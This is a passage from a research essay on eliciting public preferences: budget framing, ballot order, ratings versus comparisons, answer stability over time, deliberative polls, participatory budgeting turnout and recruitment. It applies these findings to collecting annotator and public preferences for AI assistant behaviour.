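A spending limit may not be enough to make people consider alternatives, though. In experiments with DVDs, tablets and tickets, Plantinga, Krijnen and colleagues (2018) found that poorer people neglect opportunity costs too, despite living with a tight budget every day (*Evidence for Opportunity Cost Neglect in the Poor*). This suggests that listing the alternatives matters more than the limit in getting people to consider them, so a voter may never think of a project that the developer left off.

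A budget could also make people worry too much about what they are giving up. Maguire and colleagues mention research suggesting that people overestimate opportunity costs when an outside constraint forces them to choose, because losing an alternative feels worse than it should. If that is right, thinking more about opportunity costs doesn't always lead to a better decision.

The budget in a PVE may not be enough to remind participants of opportunity costs. *Discrete and Portfolio Choice Experiments* (Boxebeld, 2025) has a chapter on whether an extra reminder, or a different way of paying, changes how much participants want to spend.

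The way people are asked to pay probably matters. Gyrd-Hansen (2013) explains that a fee for treatment reveals only what using it is worth to the patient. An insurance premium also reveals the value of knowing that treatment will be available, and an income tax also reflects people's preferences as citizens. The form of the cost can matter even when the amount is supposedly the same. *Non-monetary numeraires*, which compares ways of paying for health improvements in Uganda, cites a Korean study in which people offered far more in work than in money for cleaner river water.

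A developer could ask people how much more they would pay each month for an AI assistant that gives fewer dangerous answers, how many needless refusals they would accept, or how much longer they would wait for a reply. The answers may imply quite different values for the same improvement. A monthly price also means little to people who use the free version. Researchers face the same problem in publicly funded healthcare, where patients are used to paying little or nothing. *To pay or not to pay?* recommends explaining carefully why a survey includes a cost, because the estimates may otherwise be invalid.

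### Answering as a policymaker

In a PVE, people are usually asked what the government should do. This question is also a frame because it indicates whose interests to consider, and the Delft experiment on route choice suggests that this framing can change people's answers.

*For Whose Benefit?* (Tilstra, 2024) studied the motives of 3,046 people in a PVE about the railway between Leiden and Dordrecht. The survey asked which choices the government should make. Participants said how much they had considered the effects on themselves, on people around them and on the public as a whole. On average they considered all three, but the public interest most. Their written reasons were also mostly about the public interest, though many people gave none. Self-interest was more common among people under 35, frequent users of the line and residents of the province.

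Tilstra argues that asking people to advise the government encourages them to think of others. That is plausible, but everyone took the same survey, so the study can't show what they would have chosen if asked what they wanted for themselves.

We also learn less about people's choices from their reasons than we might hope. Residents of places that might get a new station chose that station more often than other people did, but they justified it by the benefit to the community. They may have been right, since they know the area and its needs. They may also have wanted a station near home and given the kind of reason the survey seemed to invite. Tilstra found no difference in choices between people who considered different kinds of effects. Self-interest and concern for the community often favour the same choice here, since a new station can help both the person choosing it and her neighbours.

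*Participatory health system priority setting* (Costa-Font, Forns and Sato, 2015) reports a health budget experiment that used a stronger version of the policymaker role. The 88 citizens who took part acted as decision makers responsible for "collective sacrifices". That phrase makes the opportunity cost hard to miss, but it also suggests that a good citizen should be willing to give something up.

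There is no neutral role for a developer to use instead. Suppose an annotator reads the question about the drowsy friend. If the developer asks her which answer she would like to receive, she may choose the one that gives the safe dose. If the developer asks which answer the assistant should give everyone who sends this message, she may think about the few people who would use the information to harm someone. These are different questions, so she can answer them differently without changing her values. A developer writing a rule for all users probably needs the second question, while a developer personalising the assistant for her needs the first.

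The policymaker role can also make the results less representative. Tilstra points out that the railway plans were new to most participants, who probably formed their preferences from the information in the survey. The rest of the public hasn't read that information and may reject the result. The same could happen if a developer surveyed a well-informed panel about medical privacy and then applied its recommendations to millions of users.

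### The order of the options

Boxebeld's thesis also reviews order effects in choice experiments, where people choose repeatedly between options with several features. It covers the order of the options within a question, the order of their features, and the order of the questions.

People pick the first or last option in a question more often than the others, according to Kessels and Mee (2024). Suppose two people have identical preferences, but one usually sees the cautious answer first and the other usually sees it last. If the model ignores position, the results may show them disagreeing about caution. In *Beyond Randomization*, Mao, Kessels and Mee use an experiment on product packaging to show that ignoring order can severely bias estimates of people's preferences.

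Shuffling the options helps, but it balances their positions only on average, so one person may still see an uneven mix. Kessels and Mee recommend planning the order so that options appear in each position about equally often, and including position in the statistical analysis. This is easy for pairwise labels, where a developer can show each answer first half the time, and not much harder for a longer ballot. Eight projects have 40,320 possible orders, but eight orders are enough to put each project in each position once.

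The order of features may matter less. *Valuing health and wellbeing using discrete choice experiment* compares two surveys, one listing health first and the other listing wellbeing first. Only 4 of 78 estimated weights differed significantly at the 5% level, about as many as we would expect by chance. But another analysis of the same data found signs of an effect for some features, such as hearing and mobility.

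### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Ratings and pairwise labels often give different results, though developers often treat them as measuring the same preference. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both for the same answers and compared the preference implied by each pair of ratings with the one given in the direct comparison. The two disagreed about 60% of the time, for both human and AI annotators.

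Not all of the 60% were reversed preferences, because two answers can easily get the same score on a seven-point scale even if an annotator would prefer one of them when she saw them together. But ties explain only part of the difference. In the study, people gave higher ratings to answers packed with information, while accuracy mattered more when they compared two answers.

A likely reason is that some faults are hard to see in isolation. An annotator who sees only one long answer about a medicine may be impressed by the detail. If another answer gives a different dose, she has a reason to check which is right. Comparison can also make trivial differences more noticeable, so it may not always give the better judgement. Bansal and colleagues used models that are now old, and annotators may find the errors of current models harder to spot in either format.

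In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had models write more and less assertive answers, and found that annotators noticed fewer factual errors in the assertive ones. This framing effect comes from the answer rather than the survey, so a developer can't remove it by improving the instructions alone, and might do better to have someone check the facts separately.

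Instructions do make a difference in other ways. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people compare short clips of behaviour in a simple simulated task. People can compare two clips by the total reward collected in each, or by how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour. A clip that starts in a lucky position can collect a high total reward even if the behaviour in it is much worse than the best possible from that position.

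Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed people the relevant quantities, trained them to use one standard or the other, or changed the wording of the question. Each approach significantly shifted people's choices towards the intended standard. They see this as a way to improve the data, because a reward model will learn the wrong preferences if it is built on a standard that people aren't using.

That makes sense when everyone agrees on what counts as success, as in a simple game. It is riskier when people disagree about values. A developer could train annotators to judge answers exactly as its model assumes and get very consistent labels, but those labels might reflect the training more than what people want. That is fine if the annotators are applying the developer's own policy, but not if they are supposed to represent the public.

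### Whether discussion weakens framing

People might be harder to influence if they had more time to think, but the evidence is mixed. Frederick and colleagues found signs that reminders of cost still worked in conditions that encouraged careful thought. Talking to people who have heard a different argument may help more than thinking alone.

Druckman and Nelson (2003) tested whether discussion changes the effect of framing in *Framing and Deliberation*. Participants read an article about limits on campaign spending in the United States. One version presented the limits as a threat to free speech, and the other as a way to reduce the influence of special interests. Some people then discussed the issue in small groups. The framing effect persisted when everyone in a group had read the same version, but it disappeared when groups included people who had read different versions. The articles'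 effects were short-lived in any case.

Druckman (2004), in *Political Preference Formation*, found something similar for pairs of descriptions that mean exactly the same thing, such as how many people a medical programme would save and how many would still die. The framing effect shrank when people saw both descriptions or talked to people who had seen the other one.

These results are encouraging for citizens' assemblies, but assemblies differ considerably from the mixed groups in the experiments. The researchers made sure that members of those groups had seen opposing frames, whereas everyone in an assembly usually reads the same briefing and hears the same experts. On a familiar subject such as privacy, the members' different experiences should help offset any slant in the briefing. On a technical subject, they may know too little to question it, and discussion could leave the slant uncorrected.

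An organiser can influence an assembly's result through the wording of the opening question, before any expert arrives. Suppose the assembly on health conversations starts with "How should an AI assistant protect people's medical privacy?" Members will spend their time on ways to limit disclosure. If the question is "How should an AI assistant help prevent accidental overdoses?", they will start with ways to share information. Both groups might eventually discuss the drowsy friend, but the second would treat the assistant's refusal to discuss her as a failure rather than as the starting point it would be for the first.

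The choice of experts matters for the same reason. A pharmacist can explain what happens if the assistant withholds a dose, and a privacy lawyer can explain the effects of keeping a record of the friend's name. Giving them equal time doesn't guarantee balance, since one may be a better speaker or present a disputed judgement as a technical fact. Members also can't ask about an option if nobody tells them it is technically possible.

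The briefing can cause the problem that de Geus created on purpose if it describes the benefits of one option and the costs of another. Organisers could ask people on opposing sides to review the text, and could let members call their own experts. They should also publish the briefing so that outsiders can see what members read and point out what was missing.

A developer could test how much these choices matter by dividing randomly selected people into many small groups. Half the groups would start with the question about privacy and half with the one about overdoses, and all would hear the same experts. If the two sets of groups recommended similar rules for the drowsy friend, the opening question probably had little effect. A single pair of assemblies wouldn't be enough, because they might disagree only as a result of having different members.

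## Repeated surveys: do people give the same answer twice?

People sometimes change their answers even when the question stays the same. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens by asking people the same moral questions over two weeks. In both of their studies, participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney when only one was available. The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for the other, but many dropped out, so the results cover only the 19 and 52 people who answered at least half of the 600 questions.

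There were up to ten sessions, each with 60 pairs of patients. In the larger study, the descriptions gave the years of life each patient would gain, how many elderly dependents they had, how long they had waited, how many hours they could work afterwards and how obese they were. Six pairs appeared in every session. The researchers changed the order of the patients and their features to make these pairs harder to recognise.

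They measured stability as the percentage of times a person chose her more frequent pick when shown the same pair of patients. Someone who picks the same patient 8 times out of 10 is 80% stable. The lowest possible score is 50%, but someone who chose by flipping a coin 20 times would score about 59% on average, because one side usually comes up more often than the other.

In the larger study, people were at least 99% stable on the three uncontroversial pairs and 86% to 88% stable on the three controversial ones. In the smaller study, only one pair met the researchers' definition of controversial, and people were 90% stable on it. So people departed from their usual answer to the four controversial pairs about 10% to 14% of the time, though the paper's abstract gives a wider range of 10% to 18%. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

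Two answers from the same person differ more often than these figures suggest. If someone gives her usual answer 86% of the time, the chance that two of her answers differ is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24%. Some people's answers were much more stable than others', so the average chance across people is lower, at about a fifth.

The changes don't seem to come from careless clicking. People took longer when they departed from their usual answer to a controversial pair. For one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 when they gave their usual answer. People in the larger study also saw a window where they could confirm each choice or go back, and they went back less than 2% of the time.

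A better explanation is that some decisions were close. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how much weight each person gave to each feature, then scored the patients with those weights. On the controversial pairs, people answered more consistently when their scores for the two patients were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. This is slightly circular, because changing answers on a pair also brings the two patients' estimated scores closer together. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, avoided this problem by estimating the weights from other pairs, and still found that people were less consistent on difficult decisions. Its 404 participants departed from their usual answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair.

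It is hard to learn people's values from pairwise choices. Pairs of options that a person values almost equally show the most about how she makes trade-offs, but her answers to them are also the least reliable.

### Noise or a change in how people decide

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each person's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, while models of different people agreed on 73.4%. People therefore seem to have resembled their earlier selves only a little more than strangers, although this comparison understates the difference. The models of different people used all of each person's sessions, so they probably contained less error than models trained on a single session.

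The researchers simulated people who always followed the same rules to check how much disagreement came from having so few answers per session. Models of these simulated people agreed 88.6% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between this and the 79.6% for real people as evidence that real people changed how they made decisions. But people whose values never changed could also produce this gap by wavering on close pairs, which the simulated people never did.

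Keswani and colleagues have somewhat better evidence of real change. Models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart, which we wouldn't expect if the answers were only noisy. The correlation was weak, at −0.12.

They also found that the most stable people relied more and more on the feature they considered most important. This could mean that they were working out what mattered to them, or that they were tired and had stopped reading the other features. The least stable people kept shifting the weight they gave to different features. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why someone changed, so researchers also need to ask for reasons.

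### Labels on AI answers

There is less direct evidence on AI answers. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with stored information about them and one without. Ten people returned after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had originally called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons this gap could easily be due to chance.

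The researchers responded by using only the strong preferences to build and test their reward model. This gives cleaner data but discards the weak preferences, which would have helped show how much people value personalisation compared with other qualities.

Ratings can look steadier, partly because researchers often judge their consistency more leniently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a delay with the order reversed. All the repeat ratings were within one point of the originals. But two scores picked at random from the scale would be that close 52% of the time, and similarity is a less contentious question than which answer is better. Different annotators agreed much less about overall similarity, so one person's ratings can be consistent even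 when other people's differ.

### After months and years

Economists have tested choice experiments over much longer periods. Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje (2012), in *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation*, asked 172 people in Germany about wind farms twice, eleven months apart, and reviewed three earlier studies on health and social care. Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet (2016), in *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests of Discrete Choice Experiment*, surveyed people in Switzerland three times about removing chemicals from waste water.

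| Subject | Time between surveys | Options per question | Same choice both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of knee injuries | 2 weeks | 2 | 86% |
| Social care for older people | 11 to 60 days | 2 | 82% |
| Arthritis medicine | 4 months | 2 | 76% and 87% in two retests |
| Waste water | 6 months | 3 | 63% |
| Wind farms | 11 months | 3 | 59% |
| Waste water | 24 months | 3 | 59% |

A similar study, *Temporal stability of preferences and willingness to pay* (2014), found that 57% of choices were the same after a year.

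The environmental surveys did worse partly because they offered three options, which makes it harder to repeat a choice by luck. But a gap remains after correcting for chance. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the wind farm survey scored 0.38, while the knee and social care studies scored about 0.65. The longer intervals and the survey topics may also have contributed.

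Brouwer and colleagues' results suggest that much of the inconsistency was noise. They repeated a question within the original survey for 250 people, and 80% gave the same answer minutes later. Agreement was 63% after six months and 59% after two years. If people's preferences had been drifting steadily, agreement should have fallen much further between six months and two years. Some of the 250 may have remembered their first answer, which would make the noise look smaller than it was.

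People who said they were more certain of a choice were more likely to repeat it. An AI developer could therefore ask annotators how certain they are, which is much cheaper than surveying everyone twice.

In an open-ended question, Brouwer and colleagues also asked people the most they would pay each year to reduce the environmental risk across the country. Among the 69 people with comparable answers in all three surveys, the average was 103 francs at first, 96 after six months and 84 after two years. The researchers considered these values stable because the differences weren't statistically significant. They also estimated willingness to pay from the choices of 131 people, and those estimates of 103, 77 and 87 francs did differ significantly.

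This isn't strong evidence that open-ended questions are more stable. Both averages fell by 15% to 18% over two years, and a change is harder to detect with 69 people than with 131. The choice-based estimates also depended heavily on who was included. Over the first six months, they fell among the 131 people who took all three surveys but rose from 106 to 141 francs among all 304 who took the first two. Question order mattered more than the passage of time. In the last survey, people offered 157 francs on average if the open-ended question came before the choices and 95 if it came after.

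Averages also don't show whether each person gave a similar amount each time. Liebe and colleagues cite a review of open-ended and yes-or-no questions about willingness to pay, in which reliability ranged from 0.30 to 0.95 over periods of two weeks to three years. *The Reliability of Willingness-to-Pay Responses in the Contingent Valuation Method* argues that the conclusions of past research are irrelevant to questions about random error because that research was flawed. A low correlation between two surveys is hard to interpret because it can mean either that people answered carelessly or that they changed their minds in different directions.

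### Repeating a budget ballot

No published study appears to have given the same people the same PVE twice. Because each person chooses only one portfolio, researchers also can't check consistency within a single survey the way Brouwer and colleagues did. Fairstein and colleagues' experiment can't show whether people give the same answer twice on knapsack ballots, because each person voted only once.

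Anyone who runs such a test must decide what counts as the same answer. Suppose a PVE has eight options and a person has a 90% chance of making the same decision about each. If these decisions are independent, she has only a 43% chance of choosing the same portfolio.

A budget makes exact matching even harsher. In the imaginary $10 million ballot for health conversations, someone might first choose clinicians for $6 million and retraining for $4 million. If she later decides against the clinicians, she can afford on-device chats and automatic deletion instead. She has changed her mind about one project, but three of the five entries on her ballot have changed. It would be fairer to measure the share of money that went to the same projects, 40% here, and to ask her which change she meant to make. Quadratic votes have the same problem, since extra votes for one option must use credits from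 somewhere else.

### Why averages can be stable when people are not

Suppose 1,000 people compare two answers, 600 of them usually prefer A, and 400 usually prefer B. Each person gives her usual answer 86% of the time. The expected number of votes for A is

600 × 0.86 + 400 × 0.14 = 572

If the developer repeats the survey, about 240 people will change their answer. But roughly as many will switch from A to B as from B to A, so the total for A will usually change by only about 16 votes. The same thing happened with real people in the wind farm survey, where 41% of choices changed but the share choosing each option moved by less than three percentage points.

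Large sets of AI labels can be reliable in the same way. *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports people's preferences about where advertisements appear in AI answers. The researchers repeatedly split the labels into random halves and got nearly the same overall preferences from each, with a reliability of about 0.97. The average is therefore reproducible, but this test doesn't show whether the same people would give the same labels next month.

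Averaging doesn't remove every effect of the noise. In the example, 60% of people usually prefer A, but A gets only 57% of the votes. The Bradley–Terry score gap falls from 0.41 to 0.29, and surveying more people wouldn't correct this.

The noise matters more if a developer wants to model one person, for instance to personalise an assistant. On close cases like these, 14% of that person's labels would contradict her usual preference, with nobody else's labels to balance them. A model that always predicted her usual preference would still be wrong about 14% of her new answers. The developer could ask her each question three times and use the majority answer, which would match her usual preference about 95% of the time if her lapses were independent. It could also combine her answers to many different questions. This works well if her values are steady and only her answers are noisy, but not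 if she decides differently from one week to the next.

Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model for each person and found that the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group whose answers were least stable than for the group whose answers were most stable. A single model trained on everyone's answers reduced the gap to 5 points but did worse for every group because it couldn't adapt as well to individuals.

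### What lasted after a weekend of deliberation

Random changes in people's answers tend to cancel out, but new arguments and information can move many people in the same direction. Researchers need a comparison group to find out how much deliberation changes opinions, since everyone's views may also shift with the news.

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, used a control group to study America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019. A random sample of 523 registered voters, balanced to represent the country, spent a long weekend discussing immigration, the environment, the economy, health care and foreign policy. They met in groups of about 13 and questioned experts with different views. The control group, 844 people from the same national panel, did not attend but answered essentially the same surveys.

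The researchers combined the 26 most polarised policy questions into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Fishkin and colleagues report these averages for the participants:

| Issue | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
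| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Overall | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

The participants moved left on four issues and right on the economy, while the control group hardly changed. Ten months later, most of the movement had disappeared, except on health care. About a third of the overall shift remained, but that appeared to vanish once the researchers accounted for changes in the control group over the same period.

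Other differences lasted. Participants followed the presidential campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. A year after the event, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden, compared with 44.6% of the control group, and 31.3% intended to vote for Donald Trump, compared with 40.8%. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening".

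The voting result is harder to interpret than the change in policy views. The researchers estimate that changes of opinion over the weekend raised the probability of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points, far less than the difference in voting between the groups. People willing to spend a weekend in Dallas might also differ from people who only answer surveys. Before the weekend, the two groups had similar attitudes towards people who disagreed with them, which makes such a difference less likely but doesn't rule it out.

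Fishkin and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter much if opinions later return to where they began, because a public consultation is meant to learn what people think just after hearing the competing arguments, and people naturally forget some of this afterwards. That is reasonable when participants have the authority to make a decision, just as a jury's verdict stands even if a juror later forgets the evidence.

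An assembly's conclusions are less convincing as evidence of what people will want from an assistant over the next year. If the members have returned to their old views by then, other users may not accept the assembly's rule either. A developer might still be right to adopt the rule, but it should explain the members' reasons instead of telling users that the rule is what they want.

### When stability is worth having

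If two kidney patients are alike in every relevant way, it would be unfair for one to get priority because of the day someone answered the survey. Boerstler and colleagues therefore recommend against basing such important policies on surveys that never check whether people's answers change. Inconsistency matters much less when someone is choosing between two AI answers she likes about equally, and the option to answer "undecided" would let her say so.

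But a developer that selects the most consistent annotators may get people who consider fewer factors. In Keswani and colleagues' study, people who took more features into account gave less stable answers. Someone who looks only at years of life gained can easily apply the same rule each time, while someone who also weighs dependents and waiting time will find more of the choices close. Removing the second person's answers would make the data more consistent but give less weight to the considerations that others ignored.

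It can also be unclear why people's views stay the same after deliberation. An assembly's members may have heard strong objections and found good answers to them, or they may have heard nothing new or not listened. Before and after the event, an organiser could ask members to state the best argument against their own view. A member who couldn't explain the other side before but can afterwards, and still disagrees with it, has reconsidered even though her vote is the same.

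Developers could easily adapt one approach that Keswani and colleagues suggest, which is to point out to a person that her answers are inconsistent. Suppose an annotator first says that the assistant should refuse to discuss the drowsy friend's medicines, and a week later says that it should give the safe dose. The developer could show her both answers, with the reasons she gave at the time, and ask which she stands by. The developer should discard the first answer if she says she misread the question the first time, record a near-tie if she finds the choice nearly even, and use the later answer if she has since learned something, such as how quickly an overdose can become dangerous.

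## Records of real votes and consultations: what people choose and who takes part

Most of the surveys and experiments described so far had no consequences for participants. In a real participatory budgeting vote, the city builds what wins, so people have more reason to vote carefully. The drawback for researchers is that cities, unlike laboratory experimenters, rarely assign ballot formats at random.

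*Rank, Pack, or Approve* (Gelauff and Goel, 2024) presents voting data from the Stanford Participatory Budgeting platform. Local governments and foundations, mostly in the United States, have used the platform for more than 150 votes since 2014. The data cover 124 official ballots, of which 79 used K-approval, 32 used the knapsack format and 13 asked voters to rank projects. They also include 38 research ballots, which didn't count towards the result.

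### The same voter, two ballots

In some cities, people who had cast their official vote could then vote again on the same projects in a different format. Researchers can therefore compare two ballots from the same person, which rules out differences between voters as an explanation for the results. A comparison between cities doesn't rule this out. If K-approval voters in one city pick more expensive projects than knapsack voters in another, the residents of the two cities may want different things.

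The second ballot would be useless if people clicked through it at random. To check, Gelauff and Goel measured how many dollars of spending each voter's first ballot had in common with her own second ballot and with everyone else's. In most elections, the typical voter's first ballot overlapped with her own second ballot at least as much as with anyone else's.

For 17 elections, they had both a K-approval and a knapsack vote from the same people, about 5,200 pairs of votes in all. The table shows how much more the chosen projects cost under K-approval, as a share of the city's budget:

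| Projects compared | Average difference | Elections where K-approval choices cost significantly more | Elections where knapsack choices cost significantly more | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the voter's choices | 4.1% | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| Her three most expensive | 2.1% | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Her single most expensive | 0.4% | 5 | 5 | 7 |

With a budget of $1 million, the projects on a K-approval ballot would each cost about $41,000 more on average. Five elections with differences of 7% to 14% raise this average, and the median difference across elections was 2.9%.

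The bottom row shows that voters were about as likely to pick a costlier favourite with the knapsack ballot as with K-approval, which suggests that a budget doesn't make people thrifty. Much of the overall difference in average cost probably comes from leftover money. Suppose a voter has $1 million and most wants a $600,000 park and a $300,000 road repair. If she can approve two projects, she picks these, and their average cost is $450,000. With a knapsack ballot she picks them too, then spends the last $100,000 on trees and benches at $50,000 each. The average falls to $250,000, although she hasn't given anything up.

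Gelauff and Goel used ranked ballots to separate the effect of the voting rule from the effect of the information voters see on the screen. They worked out which four projects each voter would have approved, and which she would have put in her knapsack, if she had followed her ranking. Her priorities and the information she saw were the same in both cases, but the four-project ballots cost more, by an average of 1.6% of the budget. So a budget rule lowers the average cost even if it doesn't change how closely people look at prices.

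What voters see on the screen also seems to affect their choices. In eight elections, the same people ranked the projects and filled in a real knapsack ballot. The projects on the real ballots were cheaper than the rankings implied, by an average of 2% of the budget, or about 1% without one unusual election. This is some evidence that people pay more attention to cost when they can see the limit. The effect applied mainly to the cheaper projects on their ballots.

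One weakness in this evidence is that the knapsack ballot came second in 16 of the 17 elections, so some people may have used it to support projects they had left out the first time. In the one election with the reverse order, K-approval choices still cost more, by 11.6% of the budget, but one election is too few to rule out an effect of ballot order.

The data also can't show which ballot is closer to what people really want, and nobody asked these voters which winning projects they were happier with. If a voter approves a $400,000 playground on one ballot but not on the other, she may have overlooked the price at first. Or she may have known the price all along and preferred the playground to any single alternative, but not to the three smaller projects it would displace.

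The way ballots are counted can affect the result more than the individual ballots suggest. Gelauff and Goel counted the same rankings as four-project approvals and as knapsack ballots. With four-project approvals, the most expensive winning project cost 19% more on average, while the average winning project cost only 3% more.

### Sixteen transport projects, two rankings

A PVE and a cost-benefit analysis can recommend different projects. *Contrasting the recommendations of participatory value evaluation and cost-benefit analysis* (Mouter, Koster and Dekker, 2021) applied both to the Amsterdam transport survey, in which 2,498 people had €100 million to spend on 16 projects that would have cost €386.5 million in total.

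For the cost-benefit analysis, the researchers multiplied each project's effects by standard Dutch prices: €9 for an hour of travel time, €2.6 million for a life and €300,000 for a severe injury. They added up the benefits over 50 years, discounted them at 4.5% a year and subtracted the costs. For the PVE, they used people's portfolios to estimate the probability that each project would benefit society more than keeping the money for the following year.

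The table shows the eight projects that came top in the cost-benefit analysis:

| Project | Type | Rank in cost-benefit analysis | Rank in PVE | Probability of benefiting society (PVE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly-over on the A10 motorway | Car | 1 | 13 | 41% |
| Extension of the Mac Gillavrylaan | Car | 2 | 6 | 52% |
| Faster road connection in Zaandam | Car | 3 | 15 | 35% |
| Extra lane on the Bovenkerkerweg | Car | 4 | 12 | 44% |
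| Five more traffic police officers | Safety | 5 | 4 | 54% |
| Car tunnel at the Stadhouderskade | Safety | 6 | 1 | 56% |
| Pedestrian tunnel in Ilpendam | Safety | 7 | 2 | 55% |
| Traffic lessons for children | Safety | 8 | 3 | 54% |

The four car projects ranked lower in the PVE, and the four safety projects took their place. All five cycling projects also ranked higher. Some of the weakest projects were the same under both methods, including a new bus connection that came last in both.

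Travel time accounts for much of the disagreement. At the standard prices, saving a million minutes of travel every working day is worth as much as preventing about 14 deaths a year. In the PVE, it was worth as much as preventing about a third of one death, and the estimate for travel time wasn't statistically different from zero. The two methods gave similar values for deaths relative to severe injuries, with preventing one death worth as much as preventing 8.3 severe injuries in the PVE and 8.7 in the cost-benefit analysis.

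People may still have thought travel time was important. Someone could like a faster road without caring whether it helped 50,000 or 70,000 drivers, and the model would then count her support as part of the road's general appeal.

People's written reasons are consistent with the ranking. Safety was the most common reason, with 2,502 mentions among 9,920 explanations. Some people said they wanted to spread the money across the region rather than spend it all in Amsterdam. A cost-benefit analysis that values one project at a time cannot capture that preference, just as labels on separate cases could not capture the wish to treat Ana and Ben equally.

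We shouldn't read much into small differences in the PVE ranking. All the probabilities lay between 31% and 56%, and Hernandez and colleagues found that two models of responses to this survey ranked the affordable portfolios in almost unrelated ways. People's raw choices were steadier. The share choosing each project changed little across four separate samples surveyed between June 2017 and March 2018.

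Mouter and colleagues don't say which method is better. The gap may partly reflect the difference between what people want as consumers and as citizens. An AI developer also shouldn't expect its customers' usage records and a PVE to give the same results. Usage records might favour an assistant that answers questions about doses quickly, while a PVE might favour one that checks for an overdose first.

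### Whether people felt they had learned something

Boxebeld and colleagues reviewed the eight PVEs published by 2023 and reported that participants felt the surveys had made them more aware of the issue. The most detailed figures come from Utrecht, where the city was planning how to heat homes without natural gas. Mouter, Shortall and colleagues (*Including young people, cutting time and producing useful outcomes*, 2021) found that 60% of the 617 participants felt they had learned more about the choices the city had to make, while 20% disagreed. Many commented that they liked seeing the dilemmas from the city's side.

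This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak. The researchers didn't test what people knew before and after, and people who gave up halfway didn't answer the question. The Utrecht survey also had no spending limit. Participants divided 100 points among four strategies, so what they learned must have come from reading about the options and their consequences.

The same survey asked how much weight politicians should give to the result. About 45% wanted residents' advice to count as much as experts', 32% wanted experts to count for more, and 19% wanted residents to. The other 4% thought residents' advice should play no part. In Coyne's terms, most of these people saw themselves as providing evidence and didn't expect to have the authority to decide. A developer that consults the public could ask the same question.

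### A few per cent of residents

Participatory budgeting usually reaches a small share of the people it is for. Turnout in Germany has been as little as 0.1%, according to Fairstein and colleagues, and Chicago's was between 1% and 3% in 2012 and 2014. *What Can Interactive Visualization do for Participatory Budgeting in Chicago?* (2024) gives the same range for recent Chicago rounds.

These figures look less bad when compared with those for local public meetings. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) reports that about 1 in 1,000 registered voters in the United States takes part in a local council meeting in a given year. It also describes a study of 97 cities and towns around Boston, where people who spoke at planning and zoning meetings were eight years older than the average voter and more likely to be men. In one of the towns, 78% of the people at the meetings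 owned their homes, compared with 61% of the population.

A vote with low turnout can still reflect a district's views if the voters are a random sample of residents. In a district of 50,000, a random 1,000 would give a result within about three percentage points of the whole district's view. But voters choose themselves. If 30% of residents want a playground and are twice as likely as other residents to vote, the playground gets 46% of the votes. It would still get 46% if turnout rose from 2% to 20% and its supporters remained twice as likely to vote.

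A harder ballot could put some people off, which would matter if their views differed from those of other voters. In the Stanford data, the share of voters who abandoned their ballots was about 4 percentage points higher in elections that used the knapsack format than in those that used K-approval, after adjusting for ballot length and similar differences. But cities that choose knapsack ballots may also recruit voters differently. When the platform assigned research ballots at random, fewer people abandoned knapsack ballots than rankings. Gelauff and Goel consider the question open.

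### Open invitations and recruited panels

PVEs have reached some large groups. About 30,000 people took part in the Dutch survey on COVID-19 rules, and more than 10,000 in one on climate policy. Even so, 30,000 people is less than 0.2% of the Dutch population, so the composition of the group matters more than its size. It depends a good deal on how the organisers recruit:

| PVE | Recruitment | Participants | Groups with more than their share |
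|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, Amsterdam region | Random samples from a survey company | 2,498 | Men, older people, high earners |
| Heating, city of Utrecht | Residents' panel, then social media, then a paid panel | 617 | Highly educated people |
| COVID-19 rules, panel | Panel matched to the population by age and gender | 3,358 | None by age or gender |
| COVID-19 rules, open | Open invitation | 26,293 | Highly educated people |
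| Heating, north-east Utrecht | Open invitation | 635 | Men, people over 45, highly educated people, homeowners, retired people |

A survey company's sample is also partly self-selected. In the Amsterdam region, only 26% of the 9,607 people the company recruited completed the survey. The researchers knew where participants lived, so they gave more weight to people from areas with too few responses. This weighting swapped the order of the top two portfolios and otherwise changed little.

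The two heating surveys are useful to compare because they took place in the same city. In the first, 88 participants were aged 26 to 35 and 55 were over 65. Mouter, Shortall and colleagues count this turnout of young people as a success, and suggest that an online survey suits people who wouldn't go to an evening meeting. The first two rounds of recruitment reached too few residents with less education, so in the final round the researchers paid people a small amount and asked the survey company to find more of these residents.

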